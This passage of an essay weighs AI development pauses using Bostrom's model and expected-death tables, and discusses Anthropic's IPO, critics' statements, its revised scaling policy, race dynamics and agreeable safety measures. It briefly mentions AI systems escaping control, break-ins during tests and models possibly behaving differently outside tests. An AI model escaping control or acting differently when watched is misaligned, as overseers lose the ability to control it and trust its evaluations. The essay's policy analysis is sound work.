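Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after researchers have a finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly towards AGI and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. Someone who wants speed for Bostrom's reasons should therefore support being able to pause before full deployment. His plan also assumes that people can safely keep a very capable system while they study it, which is doubtful because the 2026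 break-ins happened during tests.

### What a year's delay would cost

A simpler calculation shows which assumptions matter most. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent all of these deaths, and that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. Counting only deaths, a one-year delay is worthwhile if

p × s × 8 billion > 62 million,

where p is the conditional risk if people launch now and s is the share of that risk that the delay would remove. So p × s has to be more than about 0.78%. The table shows how many expected deaths from catastrophe the delay would prevent.

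| Risk if launched now | Delay removes 1% of the risk | Delay removes 10% | Delay removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million | 8 million | 40 million |
| 5% | 4 million | 40 million | 200 million |
| 20% | 16 million | 160 million | 800 million |

Only three of the nine figures are above 62 million. At a 1% risk, the delay isn't worthwhile even if it halves the risk. At a 20% risk, it is well worthwhile if it removes a tenth of the risk, but not if it removes only a hundredth. So two people who agree about the danger can disagree about the delay because one of them expects safety research to reduce the risk more.

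The two groups of forecasters who debated AI risk in 2023 would also disagree about whether the delay is worthwhile. At the sceptics' conditional risk of about 0.13%, it isn't worthwhile even if it removes the risk completely. At the concerned group's 23%, it only has to remove about 3.4% of the risk to be worthwhile.

The answer also depends on how much good AI would do. If it could prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would lead to about 6 million deaths, and seven of the nine figures would justify the delay. Slow clinical trials don't necessarily reduce that number, because starting a year later could put off every later cure by a year. But counting all deaths equally assumes that AI would give an 85-year-old about as many extra years as a child, which is plausible only if it can reverse ageing.

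Bostrom's model makes short delays look more harmful than this. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, he recommends waiting only eight months. His model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan. But the 62 million people who die each year are only about 1 in 130 of the world's population, because most people alive today are not old. With that death rate, the model gives a wait of about 11 years. The right wait would be somewhat shorter, because people would age in the meantime, but still years rather than months.

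Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent them from ever living, whereas a year's delay would not. If we count 72 billion future people as well as the 8 billion alive now, the required value of p × s falls from 0.78% to 0.078%. Bostrom acknowledges that his own work in 2003 showed that, on this wider view, even very long delays could be best if they made extinction less likely.

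In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving out future people. He also guesses, without survey evidence, that most people would be appalled by the trade Bostrom describes, and would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. His argument about consent doesn't depend on that guess. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even if the operation is a good bet, and Häggström likewise wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

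Consent matters partly because people have different interests. Bostrom notes that old, sick or poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young, comfortable people. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk. The people who decide when to launch might therefore take a bigger gamble than is good for everyone else.

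Even if a delay would be worthwhile in principle, an actual pause might not achieve it. Bostrom says his calculations don't on their own imply any policy, and lists ways a pause could go wrong. Development could move to less careful countries or secret military projects. Computers could improve during the pause, making AI advance dangerously fast afterwards. A pause that came too early could discredit the people who asked for it, and one meant to be short could become permanent. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds that a pause stops the danger from developing new abilities but not the danger from existing systems. Someone very worried about AI might reasonably oppose a particular pause for any of these reasons.

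### Warning about AI while building it

Concern about AI is more awkward for the companies that build it, because they could cause the disasters they warn about. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The day before trading began, a coalition led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the "MisAnthropic Statement". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the coalition accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors, which could leave people unable to follow or control what happens.

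More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, have signed the statement, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. One signatory, the physicist Max Tegmark, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning publicly that such systems could cause human extinction while privately telling prospective investors that the work gives Anthropic a competitive advantage. Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National.

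The same newsletter describes a lawsuit that Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups argue that the companies don't understand their AI systems or know how to control them, and they quote leading figures from all five acknowledging the dangers. Whether or not the companies are hypocrites, one that has said its product might escape control will struggle to argue later that nobody could have foreseen it. But the lawsuit could also discourage companies from giving warnings, leaving everyone else less informed.

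A company can warn about a danger and add to it without contradicting itself. A doctor who smokes can still be right that smoking kills. To show that AI companies are inconsistent, critics need another premise, such as the claim that nobody should build something they believe could cause a catastrophe. The companies reject this premise because they think someone else would build it with less care.

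Anthropic used this argument when it changed its safety policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that commitment. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

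Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had reached a dangerous level, governments had acted slowly, and some of the safeguards it might need later could be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a RAND report said that nobody could yet secure a model against top-priority operations by the most capable governments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless think it broke its commitments. The change weakens the value of such promises, because the original policy was supposed to restrain Anthropic when stopping became expensive.

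### Would someone else build it?

The companies' reply assumes that a rival would build equally dangerous AI at about the same time, that the company making the argument is more careful, and that its own work doesn't speed up everyone else too much.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a careless company's AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful company's AI a 10% chance. If the careful company joins the race and has a 30% chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 17%. But suppose the extra competition leaves everyone less time for safety, raising the two risks to 25% and 12.5%. The overall risk is then 21.25%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

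Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, so the evidence is indirect. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of its first one. It also developed better ways to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Center for AI Safety, however, argues that Anthropic's work on coding has advanced recursive self-improvement more aggressively than any other company's, and that Anthropic told investors this was strengthening its lead. Neither source is neutral, since the Center organised the statement and Anthropic is judging its own record. But if what Anthropic told investors is right, its work is making AI arrive sooner, which makes the last assumption harder to defend.

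The reply also depends on how much difference a careful builder would make. A careful builder would be unnecessary if AI would be safe whoever built it, and wouldn't help if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. The reply works best for someone like Amodei, who thinks the danger is serious but that skill and caution can greatly reduce it.

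A company that would lose too much by stopping alone can still promise to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic's February policy includes two such promises. If the company has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

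Both conditions will be hard to meet. Bostrom observes that nobody knows which company is ahead and that any lead is a few months. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions apply. If every company adopted the same policy while none had a clear lead or adequate safeguards, none would have to stop. They would need a government or an agreement between them to make them stop.

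According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation. If they believe this, they should support rules that would slow all of them. Their lobbying is therefore a much better test of their sincerity than whether they keep building AI. Anthropic says it wants effective regulation, but Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that the Center for AI Safety alleges it has tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York. If that is true, it would be evidence that Anthropic is inconsistent.

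Governments might not be forced to race either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states deciding whether to develop superintelligence, and finds that above a certain level of catastrophic risk, a state does best by pausing. This makes sense because winning is worth little if the superintelligence may destroy the winner. The paper uses a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys it calls very uncertain. The result is not reassuring if a rival government thinks the risk is 1%. But it does mean that whether "someone else will build it" depends partly on what other people believe about the risk, and companies' warnings could make it less likely.

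Mint points out that the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement include both people who want to slow AI down and people who want to speed it up. They could agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings without agreeing on how fast anyone should build AI.

### What most people could agree to

People who disagree about pausing AI development can still agree to test how dangerous a system is. Bostrom added safety tests to his model in eight scenarios where nobody knew how dangerous the finished system was, and they improved the expected outcome in all eight. In one scenario, the tests delayed the launch by about a year and a half on average and reduced the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they brought the launch forward by two years but slightly increased the risk. So people who want AI sooner also have a reason to support testing. But tests help only if they measure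 how a model will behave outside them, and if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

Reports of real incidents are useful for the same reason. The sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project wanted real-world evidence of dangerous behaviour before they changed their minds, and people who are worried should want to know if such evidence fails to appear. Someone who expects AI to remain under control loses little by asking companies to report when it doesn't. If only one company reports incidents, it may face lawsuits and bad publicity that its competitors avoid, so requiring all companies to report would be fairer and would reveal more.

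People should also be able to agree on some measures that take effect only when AI demonstrates a particular ability. A company might promise, for example, to improve its security if a model can substantially help an amateur make a biological weapon. People who doubt that this will ever happen can accept the promise because it requires little if they are right. GovAI reports that company policies of this kind helped lay the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

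Such promises are hard to apply when tests are inconclusive, as they were when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections as a precaution. Longer laboratory studies haven't settled the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. A good agreement would specify in advance what happens when results are unclear, and let someone outside the company decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

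Anthropic's February policy moves partly in that direction. In it, the company promises to report on the risks of its models every three to six months and to have outside experts review the reports in some circumstances. Many of its other goals are public targets that it can miss without breaking a commitment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that other companies have also weakened their promises. This is a good reason to put the most important promises into law.

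The French company Mistral, which publishes its models' weights, told Axios that it is also risky for a few companies to decide privately what is safe for everyone else. Publishing test results and using outside reviewers would partly address that worry. But because a developer can't take back published weights, it has to test for dangerous abilities before publishing them.

None of these measures would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, who want an international ban, or someone who opposes all regulation of AI. But supporting the measures doesn't require anyone to give up either position. The measures also work well alongside better defences, such as cleaner indoor air and faster software repairs.

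Concern commits most people to less than it does those who run AI companies or write laws. They can support sensible rules, take reports of incidents seriously and consider using any relevant skills they have. Sceptics can help too. When a machine learning student who doubted the danger asked Garfinkel how to contribute, he suggested talking to people who were worried and publishing even a simple blog post, because few sceptics had explained in writing where they thought the arguments went wrong.
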